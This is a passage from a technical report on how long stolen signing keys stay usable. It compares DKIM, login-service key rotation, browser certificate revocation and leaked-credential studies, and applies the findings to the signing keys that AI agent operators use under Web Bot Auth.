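Email signing resembles Web Bot Auth more closely than certificates do. Under the DKIM standard, a mail provider signs outgoing messages and publishes the public key in its domain's records. Any receiving server can fetch the key and check a signature without a certificate authority or any arrangement with the sender. The owner can revoke the key by replacing it with an empty value, but a receiving server with a stored copy keeps using the old key until it next fetches the record.

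According to *KeyForge* (2019), an industry group against email abuse recommends rotating these keys every six months, but owners often take longer. The paper assumed a two-year rotation when testing its own system, based on a judgment about common practice. It didn't measure how long owners keep their keys.

DKIM keys are harder to measure than key directories would be, because a domain can have many keys, each under a label that an outsider has to know to fetch the key. In *A Large-scale and Longitudinal Measurement Study of DKIM Deployment*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) therefore used 9.5 million key records collected over five years, as well as the headers of real emails. They found poor key management even at well-known mail providers.

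Login services appear to rotate keys much faster. When someone uses a Google or Apple account to log in to another company's website, the website checks a signed token against public keys in a file fetched from Google or Apple. Web Bot Auth's key directories are based on this file's format. *zkLogin* (2024) notes that many of these services change their keys every few weeks, so websites have to keep fetching the file. This, too, is a remark about common practice and is not based on a sample.

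The difference matters most for thefts that nobody notices. The table applies the earlier formula, before adding any cache life, to a key stolen at a random moment. It uses three weeks as an example of "every few weeks".

| Rotation interval | Where it comes from | Average use left to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | An example for login services | 10.5 days |
| 6 months | The recommendation for email keys | 3 months |
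| 2 years | *KeyForge*'s assumption about email keys | 1 year |

Login services can change their published keys often without requiring the websites that rely on those keys to do anything. But rotation can lapse, as it did for Microsoft's 2016 consumer key.

### Browsers' revocation checking in 2015 and now

The exposure window depends both on the owner's response and on whether verifiers notice it. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) examined both for website certificates in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. Using 74 scans of the internet, they found that authorities had revoked 8% of the certificates that websites were presenting, a share that Heartbleed had raised. In their tests of 30 combinations of browser and operating system, desktop browsers often failed to check for revocation, and none of the mobile browsers checked.

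Liu, Tome and colleagues also found that the list of revoked certificates Google sent to Chrome contained only 0.35% of all revocations. A website owner who revoked a certificate in 2015 therefore had little assurance that browsers would reject it.

These results no longer apply to Firefox, because in April 2025 Mozilla began giving all desktop users CRLite, which sends the browser a compressed record of revoked certificates. A thief therefore has no online query to block.

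#### How a browser can store millions of revocations

CRLite can compress its record of revoked certificates because public transparency logs show which certificates exist. Suppose there are 1,000 certificates and 20 of them are revoked. An ordinary compressed filter might flag all 20, but also ten valid ones by mistake. The filter's builder has the full list, so it can test all 1,000, find the ten mistakes and add a second layer that corrects them. The browser then gets the right answer for every certificate on the list.

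Mozilla's current format, called a clubcard, uses separate such filters for different groups of certificates, which saves space because some authorities revoke far more than others. According to Mozilla, Firefox downloads about 300 kilobytes a day on average to keep its record current.

This method would not work for agents' keys at present, because no complete list of them exists. Without one, the builder couldn't find all the valid keys that the filter flagged by mistake, so verifiers might reject honest operators.

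#### Shorter certificates and the end of online checks

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. Since January 2026 it has also offered certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week, to any website that asks for them. These contain no address for revocation checks, so browsers accept them until they expire.

The CA/Browser Forum, whose members once argued about short-lived certificates, voted in April 2025 to shorten the longest lifetime it allows for website certificates:

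| Issued from | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

With a 47-day limit, few owners will be able to renew certificates by hand, so the slow manual work seen after Heartbleed should become rarer. But the schedule, like the four-day design of 2012, limits how long a certificate is valid, not how long its key can stay in use.

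### How long leaked secrets stay valid

The newest data on how owners respond to leaks covers bearer credentials, such as API keys, that programmers accidentally publish in their code. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian (2026) retested credentials that had worked when it found them on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022, and about 64% still worked. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is serious.

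The leaked credentials that still worked did so because their owners and issuers hadn't cancelled them. Slow verifiers can't be the cause, because the issuer of a bearer credential also checks it. GitGuardian can't tell from a test whether the owner knew about the leak, so the 64% includes both failures to notice and failures to act. A signing key that leaked the same way could work just as long if it had no expiry date and its owner never rotated it.

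GitGuardian also searched public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data. The files often contain the credentials that a model's tools need. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in them and confirmed that 2,117, or about 9%, worked. Owners had not necessarily revoked the rest, because GitGuardian can test only certain kinds of credential and some of the strings may never have been real credentials.

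These counts cover only public leaks. They miss keys copied from private servers, because that kind of theft leaves nothing for a scanner to find.

### Which findings apply to agents' signing keys

Late revocation is the finding most likely to apply to agent operators' keys as well. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, most owners had still not revoked their certificates, and stolen software-signing certificates stayed valid for months. Agent operators have an easier task, but they still have to notice the theft, decide that it is real and switch their machines to a new key. The switch itself takes minutes, but an operator that has never practised the process may take days to complete it.

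The difficulty of reaching many independent verifiers also applies to operators' signing keys. In 2015, a revocation had different effects in different browsers. Verifiers of agents' signatures could differ as much in how they handle revocation, and nobody has measured how many follow the rules that Meunier and Major set.

Browser makers solved much of this problem by sending revocations directly to users' browsers. The main browser makers blocked eMudhra's certificates within hours or days because they could update software on billions of devices. No company can update every program that checks agents' signatures. Even a large proxy company such as Cloudflare or Akamai could block a stolen key only for the sites it checks signatures for.
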